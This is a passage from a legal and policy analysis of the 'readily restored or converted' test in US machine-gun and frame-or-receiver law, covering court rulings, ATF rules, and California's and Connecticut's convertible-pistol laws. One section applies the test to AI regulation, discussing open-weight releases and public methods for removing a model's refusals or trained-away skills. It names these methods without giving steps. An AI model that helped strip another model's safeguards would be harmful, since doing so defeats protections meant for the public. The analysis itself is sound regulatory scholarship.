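To reach that result, Moore began with the dictionary, which defines "readily" with phrases such as "reasonably fast" and "without much difficulty". She took the words "reasonably" and "much" to mean that a job can be done readily even if it isn't the quickest or easiest possible. She also thought the answer depends on how complex the object is. She suggested that a car that someone could restore in ten hours for $500 would probably count as readily restored, but a skateboard that needed the same time and money probably would not. Her comparison is a reason not to set one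 number of hours for every kind of object, though it leaves open why six hours is short for a rifle.

The rules of proof also favoured the government. In an NFA forfeiture, it had to show only probable cause, and the owner then had to prove that the seizure was wrong. Congress had shifted the burden to the government in most other forfeitures, but its reform left out the tax code, which contains the NFA.

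McKeown used the edition of the same dictionary that was in print when Congress wrote the clause. She found two relevant meanings, one about speed and one about ease, and thought Brown's rifle satisfied both. She suggested in passing that satisfying either one might be enough, because dictionaries list definitions as alternatives. That would make the test much broader than one requiring a job to be both quick and easy.

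Judge Griffin, dissenting in Alverson's case, took "readily" to mean promptly and thought that calling four to six hours of an expert gunsmith's work quick and easy "defies common sense". In the earlier cases he surveyed, courts had mostly applied the word to much smaller jobs, such as Woodlan's two minutes or the hour and $15 of parts in Catanzaro's case. Moore replied that those courts had only found particular guns to be well within the test and had not tried to locate its limit. She was right, but the same point applies to her own use of short jobs as support, because a ruling that two minutes of work meets the test is no evidence that six hours does.

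Griffin also quoted a 1960s legislative document that described restoration as "only a simple mechanical operation", but warned that such material has limited value. Brown's side had also offered legislative history to the Ninth Circuit, and McKeown dismissed it because it came from failed legislative efforts. Griffin's better evidence was a letter in which MK Specialties had told Alverson that nobody could convert the rifle without ruining its receiver. The letter was wrong, or at least Alverson's own expert disagreed with it, but it shows that a buyer may learn little from the seller about a gun's legal status.

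### Where the eight factors came from

Moore listed eight factors that courts had considered when deciding whether someone could readily restore a gun. Sixteen years later, ATF's *Definition of "Frame or Receiver" and Identification of Firearms* (2022) adopted the list almost word for word. It also took its general definition of "readily" from her opinion. The process must be "fairly or reasonably efficient, quick, and easy", but not necessarily the most efficient, quickest, or easiest one.

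Moore also cited three other cases. *Aguilar-Espinosa*, a 1999 ruling by a federal trial court in Florida, proposed a definition that Griffin preferred. In *Cook*, an unpublished 1993 decision, the Sixth Circuit treated a gun as readily restorable although it lacked a necessary part, because the part was on sale. The Ninth Circuit's 1982 decision in *Alverson*, which involved a different man named Alverson, concerned a gun that someone could make automatic by filing down one part.

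| Factor | ATF's definition | Cases that Moore cited |
|---|---|---|
| Time | How long it takes to finish the process | *Smith*, *Aguilar-Espinosa*, *Seven Misc. Firearms* |
| Ease | How difficult it is to do so | *S.W. Daniel*, *Alverson*, *Aguilar-Espinosa*, *Seven Misc. Firearms* |
| Expertise | What knowledge and skills it requires | *Alverson*, *Aguilar-Espinosa*, *Seven Misc. Firearms* |
| Equipment | What tools it requires | *Smith*, *Aguilar-Espinosa*, *Seven Misc. Firearms* |
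| Parts availability | Whether it requires additional parts, and how easily someone can obtain them | *Seven Misc. Firearms*, *Cook* |
| Expense | How much it costs | *Seven Misc. Firearms* |
| Scope | How far someone must change the object to finish the process | *S.W. Daniel*, *Alverson* |
| Feasibility | Whether the process would damage or destroy the object, or make it malfunction | *Seven Misc. Firearms* |

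ATF took much of its test from the museum case, in which the judge ruled against it. Seven of the eight factors appear in that case, and Moore cited no other case for expense or feasibility.

The source for ease and scope is weaker. In *S.W. Daniel*, an Eleventh Circuit case, Hill approved a jury instruction about guns that a "simple modification" makes automatic. Moore treated the instruction as an explanation of "readily restored", but ATF had written the "simple modification" wording to explain "designed", as Moore's footnote on the agency's rulings shows.

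Moore didn't go through the factors one by one for Alverson's rifle. She compared its six hours with Smith's eight, then distinguished the museum guns because Alverson's rifle had all the necessary parts. But Kraft's estimates included making parts, and a gun seems to be missing a part if a gunsmith has to make one before it can fire automatically. The 12 or 13¾ hours a master gunsmith would have needed for the museum's rocket pistols were also for making parts. So Alverson's rifle differed from the pistols more in how long the work would take, and perhaps in how hard it was, than in whether parts were missing.

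In Dodson's case the Sixth Circuit dealt with the question in a few sentences. Its version of the list omitted equipment, apparently by accident, although the judges noted that the equipment was widely available. They concluded that 90 minutes of common welding with available parts fitted "comfortably" within the standard. Dodson's expert had called the guns scrap, but that opinion did not address what someone could turn them into, which was the court's concern. The list is easy to use when every factor favours the same side. None of these cases shows how a judge should decide when, for example, the parts are cheap but the work needs a master gunsmith.

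ATF adopted Moore's factors, which concerned restoring a machine gun under the NFA, and extended them to finishing a kit or frame under the Gun Control Act (GCA). The three GCA cases it cited in a footnote as examples of ready conversion involved twelve minutes or less, less than an hour, and "a short period of time". The longer jobs, from 90 minutes to eight hours, were in NFA cases. ATF introduced these with "Cf.", which lawyers use for an authority that supports a point only by analogy. A kit maker could therefore reasonably wonder whether eight hours counts under the GCA too.

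### Why eight hours passed in 1973

Larry Smith sold a Thompson submachine gun that had a barrel full of metal and that an earlier owner had registered as unserviceable. The trial judge convicted Smith without deciding whether the gun could be readily restored, so the Eighth Circuit sent the case back for a decision on that question.

The only evidence came from Robert Scroggie, an ATF firearms officer, who estimated that the more practical of two methods would take about eight hours. The trial judge called the question "a matter of judgment" and found that a working day was acceptable given the statute's purpose. He didn't explain how the purpose led to that figure, though he may have thought that a day's work is a small obstacle for someone who wants a submachine gun badly enough.

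The appeals court then asked only whether the evidence, viewed in the way most favourable to the government, was substantial enough to support the finding. Scroggie's estimate was enough because nobody had contradicted it. The judges did not consider whether a day is the right legal limit, or how they would have ruled if Smith had called an expert who estimated three days.

The readiness test may not have been necessary. The trial judge remarked that the gun was obviously "designed to shoot" when it was made, and the Second Circuit's later ruling in *Gravel* suggests that this could have been enough, however long the repair took. But in a 2005 GCA case that ATF quotes in its 2022 rule, the Second Circuit had said that a gun with a lead-filled barrel might no longer count as designed to fire. Smith's welded barrel could have raised the same doubt.

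Other courts nevertheless used Smith's eight hours as a benchmark. Blumenfeld cited them before the end of 1973, reasoning that Catanzaro's shotgun was certainly easier to restore. In 2006, Moore relied on them to accept six hours, and McKeown cited both cases in accepting two. By 2013, the Sixth Circuit summarised the law as allowing up to a full day's work with standard machine-shop tools. A finding of fact based on one officer's estimate for one gun had become a reference conversion, much as the starter gun later did under the GCA. Griffin refused to follow the eight-hour benchmark, and the judge in *Aguilar-Espinosa* thought it stretched the test to its limit or beyond.

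In the decided cases, judges do not appear to have read "readily" more strictly in the NFA than in the GCA, despite the NFA's heavier penalties. In Smith's criminal case, the court counted a full day's work as "readily" and did not require the government to prove that he knew the gun had to be registered.

### What separates the cases

Time alone is a poor predictor of the rulings. Eight hours of work counted as "readily" for Smith's gun, but Gasch rejected a job of a little over four hours and another of three minutes. The three-minute job took place in his courtroom, where Edward Owen, the government's expert, took the barrel, upper receiver and other parts from a working Colt AR-15 in ATF's collection and fitted them to the museum's prototype. Gasch wondered why anyone who had a complete working gun would put its parts into a museum piece. He also found that the parts were available only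 from military sources, so the demonstration left out the hardest step, which was getting them.

The skill required doesn't separate the cases either. ATF specialists did the restorations in several cases the government won, and Griffin assumed that Alverson's rifle needed an expert gunsmith. He said the same of Smith's Thompson, although the Eighth Circuit mentioned only a machine shop. McKeown accepted work "even by a skilled worker" as easy enough. But Gasch counted the need for a master gunsmith heavily against the government.

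The availability of parts fits the results better. In the cases that the government won, someone could buy or make whatever was missing. By contrast, the museum's German G-3 rifle needed a barrel that nobody sold in the United States, and its T-44-E4 was one of only about 500 ever made. Gasch also noted that nobody had made ammunition for the Gyrojet pistols in some years. But scarcity has not always protected an owner. As Blumenfeld noted in Catanzaro's case, the Fifth Circuit treated a Japanese mortar as a firearm in 1972 without any evidence that its shells had existed since 1945.

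Other differences could explain the museum's victory just as well. Gasch thought that the makers or the army had turned five of the seven items into display pieces, so they were no longer restorable weapons. He also interpreted the forfeiture law strictly against the government and wanted clear proof of every element, while Moore required only probable cause. And the museum was respected and displayed its guns openly, whereas Smith had hidden his under a shed. Under Moore's rules of proof, the museum might have lost at least the T-44-E4, because Gasch called the government's case on that rifle "somewhat plausible".

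The cases are also an unusual sample, because ATF chooses which guns to seize and prosecutors choose which owners to charge. We would therefore expect most of the guns to be fairly easy to restore. The government's one large defeat came from a trial judge, whose decision doesn't bind other courts. There are too few rulings to conclude that eight hours of work always counts as "readily", or that the owner always wins if a part is missing.

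### Whose skill is the measure

In most of these cases the government relied on what its own specialist had done or thought possible. The weakest evidence was an estimate based on inspection, as in Smith's case. Rebuilding the actual gun, as ATF did with Catanzaro's shotgun, is much better evidence that the work is possible. It also reliably shows how long the work takes a specialist who already has the parts.

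But an ordinary person would usually need longer than an expert. In the 2006 starter-gun case, the expert who estimated under an hour for a person without special knowledge thought he could do the job himself in minutes. Expertise also helps before the timed work starts. Scroggie, the officer from Smith's case, used a reference book to identify the parts missing from Catanzaro's shotgun. Another agent found out that the manufacturer had closed and that Smith & Wesson had bought its stock, then travelled to a factory in Massachusetts to collect the parts. The hour covered only replacing the parts and reassembling the gun. Harvey Friend, an engineer with long experience in making firearms, testified for Catanzaro that he had asked several gunsmiths and could not get the parts.

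Blumenfeld sided with the agents because Smith & Wesson's salesmen had generally told gun dealers that the parts were available. What the trade knew is a sensible test of availability. But if a specialist takes a week to find the parts and the repair takes an hour, counting only the hour makes the gun look easier to restore than it is.

An owner who wants to challenge an official estimate generally needs an expert too. In *Harrington & Richardson*, an earlier Sixth Circuit case about a modified M-14, the owner offered none, and the court accepted ATF's conclusions without analysing the test. In *United States v. Barno*, the judge found the defendant guilty after accepting one colonel's testimony that the weapon could "readily be restored", which in effect answered the legal question. The museum could afford to call Colonel Edward Crossman, a retired army specialist in small arms, and Gasch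 preferred his testimony to Owen's. Crossman's and Owen's estimates for the T-48 rifle differed by at least a factor of seven.

Gasch doubted Owen's figure of less than four hours. He reasoned that nobody as knowledgeable as Owen, who knew exactly where to find replacement parts, would steal the rifle from the museum, so the likely thief would take much longer. Under this approach, a judge decides who might realistically try to convert the gun, then estimates how long that person would take. This suits a law against criminal misuse, but the judge has to guess about people who are not in court.

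The Ninth Circuit's 1982 *Alverson* decision took the defendant's experience into account. Moore noted that doing the same in her case would only have hurt William Alverson, since he was an expert gunsmith. An owner's skill affects how dangerous a gun is in that person's hands. But if it also determined the gun's classification, the same rifle would be a machine gun if a gunsmith owned it and an ordinary rifle if an unskilled person did, and its status could change with every sale. A manufacturer could not classify its products without knowing who would buy them.

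The *Aguilar-Espinosa* judge instead proposed a fixed standard based on a reasonably skilled and informed worker, "not necessarily expert or artistic", who uses tools common in the trade. The standard excluded the resources of a master machinist with a modern lathe. It gives witnesses on both sides the same hypothetical worker to assess. ATF's rule, by contrast, lists time and expertise as separate factors without specifying whose time counts, although the same job may take an expert an hour and a beginner a weekend.

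Moore criticised the proposal as one judge's impression with little support in earlier cases, and noted that the judge never had to apply it. She still thought Alverson's rifle might satisfy it, while Griffin thought six hours of rebuilding plainly did not. So a fixed standard of skill would not have ended their disagreement, because the judges would still have had to decide how many hours a worker with that skill could spend.

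## Tools, instructions and parts that come from elsewhere

A court, however it defines "readily", has to assume something about what the person doing the work already has. Someone with common tools, a guide and a video might finish an unfinished receiver in an hour, but nobody could readily do so with only the receiver. Opponents of ATF's 2022 rule deny that an object's legal status can depend on things that aren't part of it. If it can, who supplied those things may also matter.

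### What the seller puts in the box

When ATF classifies an unfinished frame or receiver, the rule lets it consider any templates, jigs, moulds, tools, instructions or marketing materials that the seller provides with the item or otherwise makes available to the buyer. ATF acknowledged in the rule that it had not previously examined such things. A jig holds a part in place and shows where to work on it. ATF explained that a jig can do the same job as indexing, which is marking the part itself to show where the remaining work goes. ATF already counted indexing as a step towards a finished receiver, so a seller could stay unregulated by leaving the marks off the part and putting the same information in a separate guide. Some of the rule's supporters told ATF that companies were doing roughly this.

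ATF's *Impact of Final Rule 2021-05F on Partially Complete AR-15/M-16 Type Receivers* (2022), an open letter to gun dealers dated 27 September, applied the clause to unfinished rifle receivers. A receiver sold alone is not a firearm if nobody has marked or machined the area that will hold the trigger mechanism, but an identical receiver sold with a jig is. The two photographs in Justice Thomas's dissent come from this letter. ATF also warned companies not to avoid the law by sending the parts to the same customer in separate boxes, or by conspiring with someone else to do so.

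Unlike a jig, marketing doesn't make the work any quicker, so it seems more relevant to whether a company designed a part to become a frame than to whether a buyer can readily finish it, though an advertised building time may also be a fair estimate. ATF's rule covers both. The open letter leaves some doubt about how much marketing matters, because ATF didn't include it in the list of things that a seller of bare receivers must leave out, but added later that it may change the analysis.

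### Thomas's objection

Thomas argued that a jig is not part of a frame, so it has no bearing on whether a piece of metal is one. He objected that the new rule let the mere presence of separate items change the character of the object. Gorsuch, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, answered that "if this is a problem at all, it is one for another day". He suggested in a footnote that the rule might only change the evidence used to answer the same question as before, which was how complete the frame is.

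That suggestion doesn't fit the photographs. The two receivers are equally complete, and the jig affects only how hard it is for the buyer to finish one of them. Thomas's objection is therefore a good one against the rule on frames, because the Gun Control Act's clause on frames contains no readiness test.

This argument is much weaker against the rule on kits. The act's clause on weapons does contain a readiness test, and nobody can apply it without assuming some tools and knowledge. The majority made such assumptions itself. When it found that Polymer80's kit was readily convertible, it relied on public YouTube videos that the builder in ATF's test had followed. The Court left open whether ATF may count a jig that a seller supplies with a frame.

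### What anyone can find

ATF's 2021 proposal would have let the agency consider "any available" instructions, tools or jigs, so a stranger's video could have counted toward classifying a company's product as a firearm. The final wording covers only things that come from the seller or that someone possesses together with the item. Read literally, the phrase about possession could still cover a buyer who gets a receiver from one shop and a jig from another.

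Tools, instructions and parts from other sources also count under ATF's definition of "readily", which includes how easily someone can obtain missing parts. A kit need not contain every part to be a firearm, but if a buyer can't easily get an essential one, the kit isn't readily convertible. ATF applied this reasoning in a second open letter, *Impact of Final Rule 2021-05F on Partially Complete Polymer80, Lone Wolf* (27 December 2022), which classified several unfinished pistol frames as firearms even if the seller includes no jig, tools or instructions. Lone Wolf's frame needed attachments that other businesses sold online. ATF noted that a buyer could fit them within minutes without special knowledge, and treated the ease of getting them as relevant.

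The two letters are hard to reconcile, because a jig for sale at another shop does not make a bare rifle receiver a firearm, while attachments sold the same way helped make a pistol frame one. ATF could reply that the attachments become part of the gun and that the pistol frame was closer to completion. But a jig is equipment, which ATF's definition of "readily" also lists.

Each approach has a drawback. If only the seller's own supplies count, a company can escape regulation by leaving out a jig that its customers can easily buy elsewhere, but counting everything on the market makes the company's duties depend on what strangers do. Polymer80's product illustrates the second problem. To show that a buyer could finish it in under thirty minutes, ATF cited a 21-minute YouTube video. It also cited news reports that YouTube had banned such videos but had not removed them all, and a February 2022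 letter in which five senators complained about the videos. If YouTube had fully enforced its ban, the product might have become harder to finish even though Polymer80 had changed nothing.

### When the object stays the same

The tools and parts that people can get also change over the years. ATF's account of how home gun-making became practical after 1968 includes leased equipment, online blueprints, 3D printers and cheaper plastics. ATF gave this history to explain why Congress probably hadn't expected many unmarked home-made guns to reach dealers. But it also implies that a part few people could have finished in 1968 might be readily convertible today, even if the part itself is the same.

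A gun can also become harder to restore over time. This would have happened to Catanzaro's shotgun if Smith & Wesson had run out of the old parts that agents used for it. ATF's definition of "readily" does not specify whether to judge the availability of parts and tools as of the date of manufacture, the date of sale or the date the government brings a case.

The choice of date matters more under the NFA, which punishes possession. Under the Gun Control Act, a company whose product becomes easier to finish can start complying with its next sale. But if courts used the current date under the NFA, someone could lawfully own a damaged gun for years and then commit a crime because a spare part came onto the market. The owner might have a defence of lack of knowledge, but the gun would still be illegal.

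### New Jersey's law on gun files

ATF's rule treats instructions as evidence about the part they come with, but does not regulate the instructions themselves. Some commenters asked ATF to cover the computer files used to make guns. ATF answered that the Gun Control Act does not regulate information, although someone who knowingly supplied files to an unlicensed gun business could be guilty of aiding that business's crime.

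New Jersey went further in November 2018, making it a crime to give anyone in the state who lacks a manufacturer's licence digital instructions that "may be used" to print a gun, receiver, magazine or other component. Defense Distributed, which publishes files for a single-shot plastic pistol among other things, and the Second Amendment Foundation challenged the law. On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of their case. Judge Cheryl Krause's opinion is attached to Defense Distributed's *Unopposed Application for an Extension of Time* (2026).

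The plaintiffs argued that all computer code is speech. In a case about encryption software, the Sixth Circuit had compared source code to a musical score, which communicates ideas even though most people can't read it. Krause rejected the comparison because a score has no purely functional use, while code can make a machine do something without expressing anything to anyone. She held that the First Amendment can cover code, but not purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use or intent. To decide whether a file is covered, a court must consider the code's technical nature, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for and what, if anything, it conveys.

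The Third Circuit did not decide whether gun files are speech, because the complaint listed types of file without explaining what each one did or which of them the law covered. Some were plain text files about federal gun laws, which New Jersey had not banned. Cody Wilson, Defense Distributed's director, told Courthouse News Service (*Third Circuit backs New Jersey's crackdown on 3D-printed gun code*) that the company had described its files and that the ruling was "a purposeful evasion of the question". But the trial judge had given the plaintiffs a chance to add the missing facts, and they declined.

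The plaintiffs also argued that the law was vague because a file that one programmer can use may be useless to another. Krause answered that the law does not depend on a particular programmer's ability. A file is covered if it can be used to program a printer to make a gun or component, and a jury can decide that as a question of fact. Six months later, Judge O'Connor found ATF's definition of "readily" too vague. The rulings concern different wording, and New Jersey's is easier to defend against a vagueness challenge because nobody has to decide how much work is too much. But because it tests only what is possible, it may cover a file that takes weeks of skilled work to use.

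The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April. When Defense Distributed asked for more time to petition the Supreme Court, it argued that the decision conflicts with other circuits' decisions and wrongly requires publishers to prove file by file that their code is expressive. The plaintiffs filed their petition on 10 August, according to the Supreme Court docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026), No. 26-184. New Jersey at first waived its right to respond, but the Court requested a response on 24 September, and the state filed its opposition on 25 November. At the start of December the Court had not announced whether it would hear the case.

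### Which outside aids count for an AI model

None of these sources discusses AI, but a regulator judging a released model would face the same questions. Publishing a model's weights with the data and software needed to restore a skill it was trained not to use is close to selling a receiver with a jig. Even a narrow rule like ATF's clause on frames would let the regulator take that data and software into account.

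A developer could instead publish only the weights, knowing that suitable data and software were already public, and users could alter the model just as easily. A regulator that wants to know what people can make the model do should count any aid they can realistically obtain, whoever supplied it. Who supplied the aid matters more for deciding blame, since a developer that publishes a guide to removing its own safeguards can hardly claim that it didn't expect people to use it.

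Public datasets are comparable to parts sold on the open market. A dataset that only a few government laboratories hold is more like the parts for the museum's AR-15 prototype, which came only from military sources. A fair test would also count the time someone spends finding, cleaning or creating the data, unlike the one-hour figure in Catanzaro's case, which left out the search for parts.

The rental price of the computers needed to alter a model is a better measure of difficulty than their full value, because most people who fine-tune a large model can rent them. If a regulator counted the full value, as Judge Gasch counted the value of a whole workshop in the museum case, almost any model would look difficult to change. The rental price should count only if the likely user could rent the computers, since a provider might screen its customers or refuse certain work.

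Tools that appear after release are the hardest to deal with, because a developer can't test a model with software that nobody has written yet. A standard that counted only the tools available on release day would avoid that problem but miss later dangers, as would a cost limit fixed on that day. Counting whatever tools are currently available would track the danger more closely, but somebody else's invention could then change the developer's obligations.

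A legislature could judge different people by the aids available at different dates. It could judge the original developer by the aids that existed or were foreseeable at release. For example, if a method for removing refusals had worked on most earlier open-weight models, the developer should expect someone to adapt it to the new one. The legislature could judge a website that later offers the weights for download by the aids available at that time, much as the Gun Control Act imposes duties on each commercial sale. The website could stop offering the model once it became too easy to misuse, and people who already had copies would not suddenly become criminals.

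## Regulating the gun or the part that converts it

Some common products are easy to convert, so a readiness test may cover things that millions of people own lawfully. In the kit litigation, this worry centred on the AR-15, a semiautomatic rifle that resembles the military's M-16 but fires one shot per trigger pull. In his Fifth Circuit concurrence, Judge Andrew Oldham called it the most popular rifle in America and said there were almost 20 million in American homes in 2020.

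### Oldham's argument

Oldham began by noting that ATF gave "readily" a single definition, relying on cases under both statutes. In Larry Smith's case, under the NFA, work that took a full day in a machine shop had counted as "readily". Converting an AR-15 takes cheap parts and far less work. He reasoned that if the word means the same thing in both statutes, AR-15s are potential machine guns and their owners are "felons-in-waiting".

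AR-15 owners are at risk only if the government treats "restored" and "converted" as interchangeable, because an ordinary AR-15 has never fired automatically and so nobody can "restore" it to automatic fire. Oldham drew this distinction himself, writing that a lifelong Anglican who becomes a Catholic has converted, but no one would say that she had "restored" her Catholic faith. At the hearing, ATF's lawyer came close to equating the two words, conceding that the agency took "restored" from the NFA and arguing that it was near enough to "converted" to use in a GCA rule. ATF had also read "restored" broadly in the earlier Vollmer case. Oldham's warning about ATF's reasoning was therefore reasonable, but a rule can't rewrite the NFA, and this one did not make any AR-15 a machine gun.

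He was less convincing on why courts accept hours of work under the NFA but only minutes under the GCA. His GCA examples included a dismantled pistol that someone could put together in about five seconds and a broken shotgun that needed fifteen to twenty minutes of work. He attributed the difference partly to the heavier burdens on machine-gun owners, but heavy burdens are normally a reason to read a law narrowly.

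Justice Thomas described a more direct route to the same result in his U.S. Supreme Court dissent. The NFA treats a machine gun's receiver as a machine gun, and ATF's regulations under that act use the 2022 rule's definition of "frame or receiver", including its readiness test. Thomas wrote that if an object already is what it might become, a semiautomatic AR-15 would seem to be a partly complete machine gun. He doubted that Congress would have criminalised the country's most popular semiautomatic rifle so indirectly.

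### A principle or a promise

The government told the Court that AR-15 receivers do not "qualify as the receiver of a machinegun" and that ATF had never suggested otherwise. That assurance depends on ATF keeping to this reading, and the agency had reversed its position on unfinished receivers within about fifteen months. In 2024 the government had also argued unsuccessfully to the Court that semiautomatic rifles fitted with bump stocks were machine guns.

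Gorsuch answered that the two statutes differ in date, purpose and language, so his analysis of the GCA "does not begin to suggest" that ATF may regulate AR-15 receivers as machine guns. This limits what ATF can claim based on his opinion, but he did not rule that the NFA excludes AR-15s.

The argument from different statutory language is also stronger for whole guns than for receivers. For whole guns, the NFA uses "restored" where the GCA uses "converted", and that difference protects a rifle that was never automatic. But Thomas's objection was about receivers, for which the statutes use almost the same words, each covering "the frame or receiver of any such weapon".

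The Court offered AR-15 owners only a disclaimer, but Gorsuch could have drawn a more principled answer from the majority opinion's account of artifact nouns. On that account, such a noun covers an unfinished object when everyone can see what the object is meant to be. An AR-15 receiver is a finished part of a semiautomatic rifle, so it is hard to call it an unfinished part of something else, just as a dining table is not an unfinished workbench even if an afternoon's work would turn it into one. In Thomas Kuzma's case, Judge Collins similarly said that a receiver equally suited to semiautomatic guns and machine guns is not a machine-gun receiver.

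The Supreme Court gave owners some further protection in *Staples v. United States* (1994), which requires the government to prove that a defendant knew the gun could fire automatically. That protection would be weaker if convertibility became the test, because many owners know that people convert AR-15s, and a prosecutor might argue that this knowledge met the requirement.

### Parts that are machine guns by themselves

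The NFA also deals with conversion by regulating the parts instead of the rifle. Its definition of a machine gun includes any part "designed and intended solely and exclusively" for converting a weapon into one, and any combination of parts designed and intended for that purpose. Before Congress added single parts in 1986, only combinations counted. A conversion part is now legally a machine gun even if its owner has no rifle to put it in.

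George Dodson sold such parts for three decades. In 1979 he developed an auto sear, which, together with other parts, makes an AR-15 fire automatically. In 1981 ATF classified auto sears of this kind as machine guns, but said the ruling would not apply to sears made before 1 November of that year. Dodson made thousands before the deadline and kept selling them afterwards. According to the Sixth Circuit opinion in his case, ATF began investigating after finding one in the weapons cache of a Michigan group that prosecutors accused of advocating violence against police. An agent then bought one from him by mail for $105.

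Dodson pleaded guilty to unlawfully transferring a machine gun but argued at sentencing that his old sears were exempt. Judge Boggs rejected this, explaining that the tax code let ATF excuse people for what they had done before its 1981 ruling, but did not let it exempt an object permanently. He said the ruling also could not create an exception to the ban that Congress passed in 1986, and added that automatic weapons are equally dangerous whether they were made in 1981 or 2011. The sentencing guidelines suggested 97 to 121 months in prison, but Dodson was 70 and in poor health, and the trial judge gave him 36 months.

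Boggs accepted that many gun owners shared Dodson's mistaken belief that an old sear was lawful as long as its owner had no AR-15 to go with it. So a rule can identify the forbidden part exactly and still mislead people about which dates it covers. Boggs's answer, that owners had to comply from 1981 onwards, also did little to help anyone who already had an unregistered sear and could not register it late. His reasoning might also cast doubt on the exemption for older KG-9 pistols, which ATF also based on manufacturing date.

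Regulating the part also helps to answer Oldham. A test of ready conversion depends on which parts the tester assumes are available, and an AR-15 looks very easy to convert if those parts include an auto sear. But possessing the sear is already a crime, so a court could reasonably refuse to count it as available, much as Judge Gasch discounted the military parts that ATF had fitted to the museum's prototype. The rifle would then remain an ordinary rifle, and the law would apply when somebody obtains the sear.

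Regulating the conversion part works only if the ban keeps the parts scarce. Pistols have their own conversion device, usually called a switch. Jaquan Bridges fired at police from his car on a Memphis highway, and one bullet narrowly missed an officer's head. Officers then found a Glock pistol with a switch attached. *United States v. Bridges* (Griffin and Nalbandian, 2025) upheld his conviction for possessing a machine gun, and he is serving a 108-month sentence. The law gave prosecutors a clear charge, but only after he had used the gun.

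### California's named conversion path

Supporters of newer state laws concluded that the law should regulate the pistol as well. *AB 1127 Stops the Spread of DIY Machine Guns in California*, a fact sheet from the gun-control group Moms Demand Action, says that bans on switches work but are "not enough". AB 1127, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, stops licensed dealers from selling what it calls a machinegun-convertible pistol.

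FindLaw's *California Code, Penal Code* gives the definition, which has several parts:

- The gun is a semiautomatic pistol with a cruciform (cross-shaped) trigger bar.
- Someone can readily convert it into a machine gun by hand or with common household tools, a phrase that the state's regulations define.
- The conversion consists of attaching a pistol converter in place of one named component.
- It needs no additional engineering, machining or modification of the trigger mechanism.

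The definition excludes pistols with a different trigger bar that is shielded so a converter can't interfere with it. An early draft covered any semiautomatic pistol that a converter alone could make automatic, whatever its trigger bar.

The definition still uses the word "readily", but the legislature settled most of the questions that federal judges have had to argue about. The definition specifies the tools and the added part, and it excludes any conversion that involves further work on the trigger mechanism. A court would only have to decide how much time and skill is too much, which should seldom matter for an attachment that someone can fit by hand.

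The definition also provides that moulding a piece of polymer into the rear of the frame does not exempt a pistol from the law. This is stricter than ATF's treatment of blocking bars and harder on makers, but it gives them less reason to add a feature that does little to prevent conversion.

The law doesn't make it a crime to own one of these pistols. According to Everytown's *AB 1127 Stops the Spread of DIY Machine Guns in California*, dealers could keep selling them until 1 July 2026, and can still sell stock they acquired before January and supply police. Private owners may sell to each other through a dealer. A pistol becomes a machine gun under state law only when someone fits a converter. Gun companies would also need reasonable procedures to prevent people from installing converters on guns, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1127* (2025), which analyzes the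 July 2025 version of the bill.

Another clause in California's definition of a machine gun is much less precise. It includes any weapon that ATF deems "readily convertible" to a machine gun under the NFA, according to the California Legislature's *California 2025-2026 Regular Session* text. If ATF changed its position and deemed AR-15s readily convertible, California's criminal law could change without a vote by the state legislature.

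### How the maker and the courts responded

Everytown presents the law as encouraging redesign, because a maker whose pistols no longer accept switches can sell them again if they meet California's other rules. Glock, the main company affected, has newer Gen 6 and V-series models. But according to Target Sports USA (2026), a retailer's guide to a similar Connecticut law, it was unsettled in June whether specific models in those lines qualified for the exemption. It was also unclear which other companies' pistols had a "cruciform trigger bar" in the legal sense.

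Connecticut's law, which was due to take effect on 1 October 2026, banned importing, advertising or selling newly made pistols that someone can readily convert to automatic fire. Glock sued, denying that the law covered its pistols and calling it unconstitutionally vague if it did, according to Law360's *Glock Says Conn. Ban On 'Convertible Pistols' Is Too Vague*. Law360's *Glock Says Conn. Wouldn't Clarify Convertible Pistol Sale Ban* reports that Glock later complained that state officials had given no clear answer when it asked about particular models. A maker presumably knows the shape of its own trigger bars, but it may not know whether a new design shields them well enough. Naming the conversion path in the law reduces uncertainty for makers, but they still need someone to rule on whether their designs close it.

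Judge Kari Dooley temporarily blocked the Connecticut law on 30 September, a day before it was due to take effect (Dwyer, 2026, *Judge pauses CT ban on sale of 'convertible pistols'*). In the passages quoted in *Federal Court Gives Connecticut Glock Ban The Heave-Ho* (Hutchison, 2026), she relied on the Second Amendment, not on vagueness. Dooley thought the state had not explained why a pistol made on 30 September needed no regulation while an identical one made a day later was too dangerous to sell. The state's attorney general said Connecticut would continue to defend the law.

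Legislatures often choose such dates to spare people who made or bought something in good faith, but here the date counted against the law. Boggs had also seen no safety reason to treat old devices differently from new ones. He concluded that the law should cover both, whereas Dooley took the distinction as a sign that the state had not justified covering either.

In California the challengers have had less success so far. Gun-rights groups and others sued in October 2025, but the court dismissed the case in April 2026 at the joint request of both sides (Firearms Policy Coalition, *Jaymes v. Bonta*). The federal Justice Department filed its own suit on 1 July (Zimmermann, *DOJ launches lawsuit over California's Glock ban after warning*, 2026). The department also challenged the state's list of approved handguns (*DOJ Challenges California's Ban on Sales of Glock-Style Handguns*, 2026).

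Judge Monica Ramirez Almadani refused the department an emergency order that month. *California Glock Ban Won't Be Halted After Judge Denies DOJ Motion* (Edwards, 2026), an article on a gun-rights site, quotes her reasons. The department had relied on a statute about patterns of misconduct by law-enforcement officers, and she found this use of it novel and "not obviously sound". She also saw no irreparable harm, because people could keep their pistols and still had lawful ways to buy more. She acknowledged that the claim about restricted access might have merit, and she left the constitutional question undecided.

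Maryland passed a similar law in May 2026. The National Rifle Association and the Second Amendment Foundation sued within hours, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. CT Mirror's *SCOTUS to consider striking down CT assault weapons ban* (2026) reports that the Supreme Court has agreed to consider whether state and local bans on semiautomatic rifles violate the Second Amendment. The Court's decision may affect all these cases.

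### What each design covers and misses

The table applies three regulatory designs to the same objects. The "general test" is a hypothetical rule covering any gun that someone could readily convert to automatic fire. "Regulated parts" are those the NFA treats as machine guns, and the "named path" is California's definition.

| Object | General test | Regulated part | Named path |
|---|---|---|---|
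| Unaltered AR-15 | Probably covered | Not covered | Not covered, because it is a rifle |
| Auto sear with no rifle | Not covered, because it is not a gun | Covered | Not covered |
| Pistol with a cruciform trigger bar and no converter | Probably covered | Not covered | Covered when a dealer sells it, if a converter fits |
| Sporting rifle that one small change makes automatic, with no special part | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
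| Pistol redesigned to resist existing converters | Depends on the work that remains | Not covered | Probably not covered |

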